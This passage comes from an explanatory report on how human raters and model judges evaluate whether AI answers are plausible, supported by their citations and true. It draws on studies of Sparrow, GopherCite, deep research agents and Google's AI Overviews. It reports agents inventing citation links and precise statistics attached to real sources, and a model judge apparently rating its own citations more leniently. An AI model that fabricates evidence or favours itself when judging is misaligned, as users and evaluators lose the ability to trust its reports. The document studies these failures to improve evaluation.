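For another 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure its wording was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest replies were about nine words long and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with none). They also had much more confidence in answers that were worded as sure.

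Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found a less regular effect of length. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with explanations written by GPT-5. In seven of the explanations, they changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could find the error without knowing the subject. The estimated chance of judging these seven correctly was 25% for short explanations, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Only two or three of the seven were of each length, so the differences may come from the problems rather than the length. Even with medium explanations, participants missed almost half of the errors.

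Omissions are especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a moral scenario and an AI's reasoning about it, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% reported an error, compared with 66% when it included an invented detail, 39% when it was missing a step, and 15.5% when it had no error. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about two-fifths compared with a neutral one, but made no clear difference to how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Moral verdicts are harder to check than factual ones, so these percentages may not apply to factual claims. But factual claims can also mislead by omission, as the claim about the gene CHEK2 did by leaving out the word "common".

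Labels next to an answer seem to matter less. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some labelled with the chatbot's confidence or its sources. These labels slightly changed how accurate people thought the answer was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever label they saw. Raters in an evaluation usually don't learn which answers were correct, so the influence of presentation remains.

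### Whether knowing the subject helps

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most ChatGPT users thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on familiar subjects, though one judged by whether the wording seemed odd. This is weak evidence that they could, because people can only recall the errors they noticed. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear advantage for participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic. When shown GPT-3.5's explanations for a random pair of answers, one correct and one incorrect, these participants were more confident in the correct one 60% of the time, compared with 58% for other participants.

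However, people who think they are knowledgeable are not necessarily experts, and these participants seem to have known little beyond what the models could provide. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When their answers differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Specialists recognise some errors that others would miss. When ten of them reviewed AI answers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five worried about wrong statements that sounded plausible and would mislead non-experts. But the specialists in the DeepFact experiment accepted many planted errors in their own fields, even with time to look things up. People who judge quickly by whether an answer sounds right are unlikely to do better.

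### What raters judge well

The crowdworkers who missed most factual errors were much better at judging relevance. They marked 6.3% of the ordinary answers as straying from the request, while Hosking and colleagues marked 10.2%. For authoritative answers, the rates were 3.9% and 5.3%, and both groups marked 14.6% of the cautious answers. The two groups may have marked different answers, but an authoritative tone did not lead the crowdworkers to miss irrelevance as it led them to miss factual errors.

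In another test, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer below the one next to it more than 97% of the time. They also agreed far more on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

These results are a good reason to ask raters whether an answer is plausible, as in GopherCite. Raters can identify replies that don't answer the user fairly reliably and with little effort. The conversational version of Gopher gave several such replies. When asked why Swiss watches are so sought after, it said "Because they are Swiss", and when asked about a film, it told the user to rephrase the question. Raters who judged only support would have accepted the strawberry answer.

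Raters also mark some absurd answers as not plausible. For example, when a user asked about the lines on their palm, GopherCite answered, "It means you are a heartless pig", and quoted a joke article. Knowledgeable raters will recognise other absurdities, but under GopherCite's instructions, raters who happen to know that an answer is false should mark it as unsupported, so their knowledge need not affect the plausible rate.

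Raters have to understand the question. One user wanted the "first day collection" of *Mission China*, a film in the Indian language Assamese. GopherCite answered "approximately Rs 39-lakh" (3.9 million rupees) and quoted a news article that gave that figure for the film's takings. This looks like a direct answer to the question, but raters marked it as neither plausible nor supported. They all lived in the United Kingdom and may not have known that "collection" means box-office takings or that a lakh is 100,000.

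### What a high plausible rate means

If raters apply the instruction correctly and find 90% of an agent's answers plausible, at most 90% of the answers can be both true and responsive to the question, because the other 10% are not proper replies. But all of the plausible answers could still be false, like the date of the rugby match. A low plausible rate is therefore a sign of a problem, but a high one is very little evidence that the answers are true. Two agents could both score 95% even if one gives far more false answers than the other.

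The plausible rate also sets an upper limit on the supported-and-plausible rate. On short factual questions, about 90% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and 80% were both plausible and supported, so about 10% were plausible but lacked adequate evidence. Fewer answers were plausible on questions that needed an explanation. For the version trained to score well with the reward model, the plausible rate fell further as the software picked the highest-scoring answer from more candidates. Evaluators can see such a fall only if they report the plausible rate separately.

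### Wording the question

Leaving the word "plausible" out of the question is safest, because raters may understand it differently. Warren and colleagues saw this happen with "confidence" when they interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

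Evaluators have sometimes encouraged this confusion. When Menick and colleagues had raters compare GopherCite's answers with answers from Reddit, they again defined a plausible answer as a reasonable reply. But a few lines later in the instructions, they told raters to prefer answers that convinced them the answer was correct. Sparrow's raters were given an explanation of "plausible" that also mentioned possible truth, so they may have rejected some sensible replies that they thought were false.

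A clearer question would be:

> Does this reply answer what the user asked? Ignore whether it is true, how well it is written and how sure it sounds. A wrong date still answers the question "when?"

Instructions for model judges commonly tell them what to ignore. For example, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells its fluency judge not to penalise false or implausible claims. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) split the quality of an explanation into yes-or-no questions, and judge whether the explanation is coherent and appropriate separately from whether its evidence is plausible.

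Clear instructions may not be enough to keep raters from confusing relevance with truth. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge each kind of error separately, and gave the example that a correct but irrelevant answer should still pass on facts. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in answers that had been moved to a different request, which doesn't make their facts any less true. Raters who had looked for specific errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. It is therefore better to have different people judge relevance and truth.

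Evaluators can also test whether raters have understood the rating question. Menick and colleagues gave raters four practice examples, explained the right ratings afterwards, and discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. Such a set should include a true answer that doesn't address the question and a false answer that does, because a rater who rejects the false one is judging truth. The instructions should also cover how to treat "I don't know", which is a reasonable thing to say in conversation but gives the user no answer. Counting such replies separately avoids rewarding an agent for declining to answer or penalising it for being honest.

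To find out whether claims seem likely, an evaluator can ask a separate group of raters for the probability that each one is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did, and report the result as the raters' belief. The evaluator also needs a separate question to find out whether an explanation convinces people. But raters cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because they see only the text and not the process that produced it.

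## Judging whether the cited evidence supports the claim

A rater reads the cited evidence and decides how much of the answer it supports. This takes longer than judging whether the answer makes sense, but raters can often do it without knowing the subject. Their verdicts depend partly on how evaluators word the rating question.

### Two ways to ask

Menick and colleagues told GopherCite's raters, "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information, or if the quotation was irrelevant to the question or the answer. They also had to mark it as unsupported if they knew it was false, even when the quotation agreed with it. The instructions forbade outside searches, so raters had only the quotation and the page title as evidence.

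In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) describe a test called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree that it holds "according to" the source. Raters reject it if it leaves out important context, changes even a small detail or misleads through its wording. They don't judge whether the statement or its source is true, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of sources separately.

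The two tests can give different results for the invented bridge that opened in 1931. An agent answers "1913" and quotes the tourist leaflet with the misprint. According to the leaflet, the bridge has carried traffic since 1913, so the answer passes Rashkin and colleagues' test for any rater. Under GopherCite's instruction, a visitor should accept the answer, but a local historian should reject it.

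GopherCite's clause about known falsehoods therefore makes the support rating depend partly on whether the answer is true, but how much depends on what the raters know. Better-informed raters will produce a lower support rate for the same answers. The clause also has little effect when few raters know the facts, because Menick and colleagues used the majority verdict. If each of three raters independently has a 20% chance of knowing that an answer is false, at least two of them will know it only about 10% of the time.

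Raters did not always follow the clause either. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked this as supported, although their comments suggest they could see such answers were not true. The answer should probably also fail the "according to" test, because it leaves out that these firemen are fictional.

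The "according to" wording gives a figure that is easier to interpret, since it should not change with the raters' knowledge of the subject. An evaluator can still record what raters know by asking about it separately:

> How much of the claim does this source state or clearly imply? Answer "all of it", "part of it", "none of it" or "I can't understand the source". Ignore what you know about the subject.
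>
> Separately, do you know this claim to be false?

Menick and colleagues also tested how much support ratings change when the answers stay the same but the evidence differs. They took reference answers to 115 short factual questions and paired them with different evidence. Raters found 83.5% of the answers both supported and plausible when the evidence was a paragraph that a person had picked out as containing the answer. This fell to 51.3% with the sentence whose wording was closest to the question and answer, 19.1% with the first sentence of the article, and 3.5% with a random sentence. The raters were clearly reading the evidence, but an evaluator who took these rates as measures of truth would have concluded that the same answers were mostly true or almost entirely false, depending on the evidence.

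### From a cited answer to a set of verdicts

The evaluator first has to decide which claims each citation covers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, matched each sentence only with the citations inside it. Onweller and colleagues wrote software that also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence. Liu and colleagues would count the last sentence as supported and the other three as uncited, while Onweller and colleagues' software would count the citation as failing to support those three. Writers place citations both ways, so neither rule is always right.

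The rater also has to understand the claim. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a system answering "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, where the claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. They hid the source until raters had decided whether the answer was clear, because raters who see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the answer.

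The next step is to confirm that the source exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this with software that tried to load every cited web address. When a page failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy there meant the page had existed and later disappeared. If there was no copy, the agent had probably invented the address, though the archive lacks many real pages.

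Across ten models and agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of cited links failed to load, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Deep research agents invented a higher share of links than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%), but there were only two such agents, and their rates differed widely (13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's). Most of these models are now old, and the problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of broken links fell below 1%.

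Checking software can also report real sources as missing. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited the citations of agents that answered open questions in biomedicine. At first, the software counted a paper as missing whenever a server refused a request because of too much traffic. This inflated the count of invented papers more than tenfold. After the correction, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations pointed to nothing.

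The rater then reads the source and judges how well it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues used three levels: full support if the source backs everything in the statement, partial support if it backs only some of it, and no support if it backs none. If a statement had several citations, raters also judged whether the sources together supported all of it.

Evaluators also need a rule for claims without a citation. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted only things like questions to the user and remarks about the system itself. Sparrow's developers were more lenient and accepted common sense as backing. If evaluators skip uncited claims, agents can easily improve their scores by citing only the claims they can back up.

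### How much evidence to show

A short quotation saves the rater from searching a page for the relevant passage. After practice, Rashkin and colleagues' raters took an average of 73 seconds to judge a conversational answer, usually against a passage or a single sentence. They took an average of 264 seconds to judge a summary against a whole news article, though part of the difference arose because summaries are longer than answers.

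A genuine quotation can misrepresent the page it came from. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used a model judge to compare extracts with the full pages from which two deep research systems had copied them. The full page did not support the extract in 3.8% of cases for one system and 6.4% for the other. Raters who see only the extract cannot detect this, or tell when a system has picked the one passage that suits its answer.

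Some claims also need more support than a single quotation can give. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require a list of every president's occupations. Other claims depend on combining several facts. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer that gives the trilogy's total as 558. The rater has to add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy. Raters differ in how much reasoning they accept, so the instructions should state whether simple arithmetic and general knowledge are allowed.

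One quotation is usually enough for raters to judge whether a short factual answer is supported. For research reports, they need the whole page and every source cited for the claim, preferably with the relevant passages highlighted.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues turned these verdicts into two figures that evaluators still use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, out of all statements that need a source. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements:

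citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that count as supporting ÷ all citations

A citation counts as supporting if it fully supports its statement. A partly supporting citation counts only if the sources cited for the statement fully support it together and none of them does so alone. This avoids penalising an agent for combining two sources that each support half of a statement.

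Suppose an agent makes five claims about the invented bridge and gives six citations, labelled A to F:

| Claim | Citations | Claim fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A: full support | yes | A |
| It is made of steel and has three arches. | B: mentions only the steel; C: mentions only the arches | yes, by B and C together | B, C |
| Its engineer finished the design in 1928 and won a prize for it. | D: gives the date but no prize | no | none |
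| About 9,000 vehicles cross it each day. | E: full support; F: a page about repainting | yes, by E | E |
| It is the longest bridge in the county. | none | no | none |

Three of the five claims are fully supported, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 67%. An evaluator who wants a single figure can take the harmonic mean of the two, which is 63% here.

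Recall and precision are each easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. An agent that cites hundreds of pages after every sentence will probably include the right one, which gives high recall and low precision. An agent that correctly cites a source for only one claim has perfect precision but very low recall.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Raters still found the answers fluent and helpful, and they rated the engines with the most precise citations as slightly less helpful. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Bing Chat, which had the most precise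 citations, often copied its sources closely. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, which were well supported but did not answer the question.

### How often current agents' citations hold up

Working links are now common, but support is not. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues published results for 14 models that had written cited reports on questions from a set of 130. Here are seven of them:

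| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Claims supported by the cited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The "Fact Check" score in the last column measures whether the cited source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and nearly all led to a relevant page, yet more than half of its claims failed this check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored well above its successor, so newer models did not always do better. Developers have released several newer models since this test.

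Cited sources also supported a smaller share of claims as agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most links still worked and led to relevant pages, so the agents were finding suitable sources but misreporting them or attaching them to the wrong claims. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models lose track of details when they have too much material.

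Part of the drop could come from the scoring. Because the model judge compares each claim with one cited page at a time, citations B and C in the bridge example would both score 0, although together they support the claim. Only A and E would pass, giving a score of 33%, compared with a citation precision of 67% by Liu and colleagues' formula. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more claims that combine information from several pages, and such claims lower its score under this method. The score also falls when the agent meant a citation to support only the last sentence, because the method applies the citation to earlier uncited sentences too.

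The judge's accuracy is also uncertain, because Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Even with 100 reviewed judgements, if 10 were wrong, the judge's real error rate could be between about 6% and 17%. The low scores are still a reason for concern. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because the same judge scored every model.

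Jeong's audit seems to give a much better picture. It covered three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run): GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. A model judge, using the title and abstract of each cited paper, rated 15.9% of 4,649 real citations as giving no support for their claims. In one case, an agent wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a study about eyes. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial, but it gave the wrong reference number, so the cited study did not support the claim.

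The 15.9% excludes citations that only partly supported their claims, which Onweller and colleagues would have counted as failures. Jeong gives the share of partial support as 46.7% in one place and 28.1% in another, so either 37% or 56% of the citations fully supported their claims. The first figure is just below the range of 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for the leading models, and the second is within it. Two evaluations of similar agents can therefore produce scores of 84% and 37% for almost the same performance if only one counts partial support as success.

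### Where the errors come from

Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors through three open-source deep research systems in August 2026. In these systems, several agents pass information along. Searchers extract or summarise material from web pages, researchers write notes from this material, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A model judge starts with a faulty sentence in the report and looks for support in everything the orchestrator received. There are four ways the orchestrator can be at fault:

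- It invented the content, because nothing it received fully supports the sentence.
- It relied on material that had no citation.
- It used cited material but left out the citation.
- It kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

If the sentence matches the material and has the right citations, the orchestrator did not introduce the error. The judge then moves back to the agent that wrote the material and repeats the check, until it finds the error or reaches an original web page.

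| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were problems with citations rather than invented content. MS-Agent's reports, for example, sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page. Such errors lower the support rate, but the claims may well be true. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to real sources, which is a more serious problem. An evaluator who sees only low citation recall can't tell which of these problems a system has.

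Agents did best when they worked from a single page. Those that summarised or quoted one page made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of samples. AI-Q's searcher also wrote summaries that combined all the pages found in a search, and 62% of the sampled sentences from these summaries contained a mistake. This fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that claims are less well supported as agents gather more material.

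Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q, either telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations or giving it the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gain is plausible but not certain. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the extracts.

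### How reliable human and model judges are

Several of these studies measured how often judges agree about support. In the figures below, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figures come from different tasks and rating scales, so small differences between them mean little.

| Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Trained raters with one another (Rashkin and colleagues, four datasets) | 0.69 to 0.79 |
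| Trained raters with two experts (Rashkin and colleagues, two datasets) | 0.54 and 0.61 |
| Graduate students with one another (Hirsch and colleagues) | 0.71 |
| Model judge with the students' final labels (Hirsch and colleagues) | 0.62 |
| Two model judges with each other (Jeong) | 0.76 |
| Non-experts compared with model judges (Jeong) | 0.29 and 0.51 |

Trained raters agree fairly well, but their agreement depends on how they are trained and selected. When Menick and colleagues first recruited raters for GopherCite, only 24 out of 100 matched the researchers' own ratings closely enough to join the regular team. Rashkin and colleagues' raters could set aside any source that required expert knowledge to understand, and the agreement figures exclude those sources. This made their task easier than checking reports from deep research agents, which often cite technical papers.

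Less expert raters tend to err by being too generous, so their support rates are more likely to be too high than too low. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, the experts were more critical, mostly where the answer or the source was vague. For example, one source mostly referred to a musician only as "mayer", while the answer called him John Mayer. The less expert raters accepted the answer as supported but the experts did not, possibly because the source left some doubt that this was the same person. Jeong's non-experts likewise found fewer unsupported citations than the model judges did.

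Model judges are cheap enough to check thousands of citations, but the choice of judge affects the result. Jeong's main judge was GLM-5.1, one of the three models under test. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the citations instead, the share without support fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus on the other two models' citations but more lenient on its own (56.7% without support, against 64.9% with Opus as judge). This would fit a judge favouring its own citations, though the comparison rests on only about a hundred citations. Using a judge from a different developer is safer.

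Hirsch and colleagues' judge chose the same label as the students for 76% of 50 sentences. Its task was harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict because it had six labels to choose from, and some disagreements were only about the type of error. Still, a judge that disagrees with people on about a quarter of cases is better suited to comparing systems than to deciding whether a particular claim is supported.

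### Whether people read the sources or just like seeing them

Outside formal evaluations, many people seem to respond to citations without reading them. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two chatbot answers users preferred and found that they favoured answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29, where a positive number means that such citations make an answer more likely to be preferred. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

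In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have exposed poor sources, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check.

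Having citations may matter more than how many there are. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no clear effect of the number of citations, or of the news sources' quality or political leaning, when both answers cited at least one news source. This doesn't show that users are indifferent to quality, because limiting the analysis to those pairs leaves fewer comparisons and makes any effect harder to detect.

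Researchers appear to be more discerning when they judge answers about scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its raters preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, accounting for the answers' length and content and which models wrote them. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its sources were more varied than the other answer's by a typical amount, and fell by 3.5 points when it had more citations. These effects are small, and experts may sometimes still favour a long reference list. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations almost decided the outcome of votes on literature reviews.

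Model judges can also be swayed by appearances. Hou and colleagues asked four of them to choose between the same answers the researchers had judged. The models were told to consider the "appropriate use of citations" but were not given the sources, so they could not check whether the citations supported the claims. All four favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers had. The same difference in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers.

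Asking raters which answer is better or more trustworthy therefore can't replace asking whether the evidence supports the claim. Raters also need a reason to read the evidence. Liu and colleagues had raters copy out the sentences that supported each claim, which is hard to do without opening the cited page. Evaluators can also attach random quotations to some answers, as Menick and colleagues did, and see whether raters still mark those answers as supported.

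## What happened when the same systems were rated both ways

Several research teams have measured both how often a system's answers are supported and how often they are true. Usually they publish the two rates but not how the verdicts on each answer line up. If both rates cover the same answers, they still limit how many answers can have passed both tests. Let *s* be the share of answers that passed the support rating and *t* the share that were true:

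share that passed and were true = at least *s* + *t* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of *s* and *t*

Suppose 80% of answers pass and 60% are true. Then between 40% and 60% of all answers both pass and are true, so between half and three-quarters of passing answers are true. These limits don't depend on how raters think, but they assume both rates are accurate. Small samples and mistaken verdicts make the real uncertainty larger.

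### Similar rates for Sparrow, from different conversations

Glaese and colleagues published both kinds of figure for Sparrow:

| | Support rating | Truth check |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Paid raters | Some of Sparrow's developers |
| What they used | The reply and a fragment of a search result | The reply, general knowledge and outside sources |
| Conversations | Opened with a line from a test set, half of it questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 100 free conversations in which people asked factual questions and follow-ups |
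| Replies counted | 220 that needed facts and came with evidence | Replies with checkable claims, with or without evidence, except those marked "unsure" |
| Result | 78% supported and plausible | 82% true or mostly true, 63% true |

The 78% support rate and the 82% truth rate come from different replies to different questions. The truth rate is 4 points higher only if "mostly true" counts as true. Under the stricter standard, it is 15 points lower than the support rate.

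Leaving out the "unsure" replies probably raised the truth rate, because false claims can be hard to refute. If the developers were unsure about 10% of the replies, for example, they confirmed only 74% of all replies as true or mostly true. They were also judging their own agent, which may have made them more generous.

Even if both rates had come from the same replies, they would be little help in judging whether passing the support rating is related to truth. Anywhere from 77% to 100% of the passing replies could be true or mostly true, and that range includes the 82% expected if passing had nothing to do with truth.

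The figures are also less precise than they look. Glaese and colleagues give the 78% a 90% interval of ±0.028, but with 220 replies, 0.028 is one standard error. A 90% interval is about ±0.046, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 83%. This range is too wide to distinguish Sparrow from a version without the final stage of training, which scored 76%. The 82% has a margin of ±0.032, which is consistent with about 145 replies if it is also one standard error, or about 390 if it is a 90% interval. Replies from the same conversation share a topic and often a source, so their errors tend to cluster, which adds uncertainty.

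The 78% also leaves out replies without evidence. Sparrow gave evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it was needed, so about 66% of those turns (0.84 × 0.78) got a plausible reply with adequate evidence. Omitting evidence was not always a failure. Glaese and colleagues examined such cases and found that in about half of them, raters no longer thought evidence was needed after seeing the reply. In some of the others, Sparrow had rightly declined to answer a medical question.

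The truth check also included a version of the underlying model that never searched the web. Of its replies, 63% were true or mostly true, 19 percentage points fewer than Sparrow's. This is reasonable evidence that searching and training made the answers more accurate. But raters could not judge whether evidence supported the second system's replies, because it gave no evidence. Sparrow is therefore the only system in the study with both rates, so the study cannot show whether support ratings would rank several systems correctly by accuracy.

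### Sparrow's ratings, reply by reply

The developers released the conversations from the truth check, which allows a better comparison. DeepMind's *About RL@8 (Sparrow) samples DPC samples* contains separate truth and evidence ratings for each reply. The developers gave both, so the ratings can show how support relates to truth in the developers' judgement, but not how well the paid raters did.

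The developers rated 23 replies for truth in the first three Sparrow conversations and marked all of them true or mostly true. They rated the evidence supportive or mostly supportive for 20 of these replies and mostly unsupportive for two, and were unsure about one. In one of the two poorly supported replies, Sparrow correctly explained that the distance around the equator is greater than the distance around the poles because the Earth bulges at the equator and is flattened at the poles. The evidence gave only the distance around the poles and a note about Eratosthenes, who measured the Earth's circumference.

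These three conversations therefore contain true replies with poor evidence but no false replies. Finding out whether false replies tend to have worse evidence would require tabulating the rest, including the roughly 18% that the developers marked as false or mostly false.

The labels would limit what such a table could show. DeepMind calls them cursory and warns readers not to rely on them, and some are questionable. When a user asked what "non-polar" means, Sparrow replied that the molecules have no electric charge, and the developers marked this as true. But polar molecules such as water have no overall charge either; they differ from non-polar ones in how charge is spread within the molecule. The developers were also inconsistent about replies with almost no factual content. Sparrow twice apologised that, as a computer program, it knew no recipes, and offered to help find some online.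 The developers labelled one of these replies "not applicable" and the other "true", which counts towards the truth rate.

The developers first rated whether a reply was true, with instructions to ignore the evidence, and then rated the evidence. A convincing quotation beside the reply could still have influenced the first rating. Having different people make the two ratings would avoid this.

### False answers that passed

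GopherCite provides a more direct comparison, because raters judged the same answers in both ways. The questions came from TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2021), a test designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Menick and colleagues first showed raters each answer with its quotation and asked the usual questions about plausibility and support. In a separate task, raters saw the answer without the quotation, next to TruthfulQA's examples of correct and incorrect answers. They judged whether the answer was literally true of the real world and whether it was informative.

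Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful. At least 62% of the supported and plausible answers were therefore not truthful (59.3 − 22.4 = 36.9% of all answers). The share is higher if some truthful answers were not rated supported and plausible.

Gopher, which does not search, gave truthful answers 31.0% of the time, so searching and quoting had not made the answers more truthful. Part of the difference arises because Gopher avoided the question more often, and TruthfulQA counts such replies as truthful but uninformative. Raters found 96.9% of GopherCite's answers informative, compared with 82.2% of Gopher's. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was about equal, at 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher.

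The answers about Red Bull's "wings" and the book-burning firemen, described above, both come from this test. Menick and colleagues point out that a truthful answer about Red Bull would have been hard to support, because web pages rarely state that a drink does not make people grow wings. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use. It found an article debunking the myth that the figure is 10% and answered "all of it", which was rated both supported and true.

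The 62% does not carry over to ordinary questions, because the test uses questions chosen to mislead. It also judges answers by their literal truth, though someone who asks what Red Bull gives you may well want the slogan and would not be misled by it. The raters had not practised on fiction, satire or advertising, and Menick and colleagues think that more attention to such cases could narrow the gap. The experiment does show that most supported answers can be false when the questions are misleading enough.

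GopherCite's better-known result, 80% supported and plausible on short factual questions, has no matching truth rating. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues also object in *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) that this result is hard to interpret. Menick and colleagues started with 307 questions, but raters could skip items, and only 115 questions had a rating for every system compared. About 92 of those 115 answers passed. If the other 192 answers had all failed, the rate would have been 30%, and if they had all passed, 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but if raters tended to skip questions that were hard to judge, the 80% is too high.

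### Correct answers without full support

In an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, the support rate was far below the share of correct answers. Oumi, a startup that makes software for building AI models, did the analysis for the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026.

Oumi typed questions from SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with answer keys, into Google Search and recorded each AI overview and the passages it cited. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare the overviews with the answer key, and its own model judge, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence. In February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 model was writing the overviews, 91% gave the correct answer, but 39% both gave the correct answer and had every claim supported by the cited passages.

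These two figures leave one number unknown, the share of overviews that were fully supported but wrong. Calling it *x* gives this table:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully supported** | 39% | *x* |
| **Not fully supported** | 52% | 9% − *x* |

Since 9% of the overviews were wrong, at most 9% were both wrong and fully supported. Another 39% were correct and fully supported, so fully supported overviews made up at most 48% of the total, and at least 81% of them were correct (39 out of 48). But only 43% of the correct overviews were fully supported (39 out of 91), so a reader who trusted only fully supported overviews would have rejected more than half of the correct ones.

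The figures don't establish whether full support helped to identify correct answers, because that depends on *x*. At least 85% of the overviews without full support were correct (52 out of 61). If *x* is zero, every fully supported overview was correct, compared with 85% of the others. If *x* is about 4%, the two groups were equally accurate. If *x* is 9%, the fully supported overviews were less accurate, with 81% correct compared with 100% of the others.

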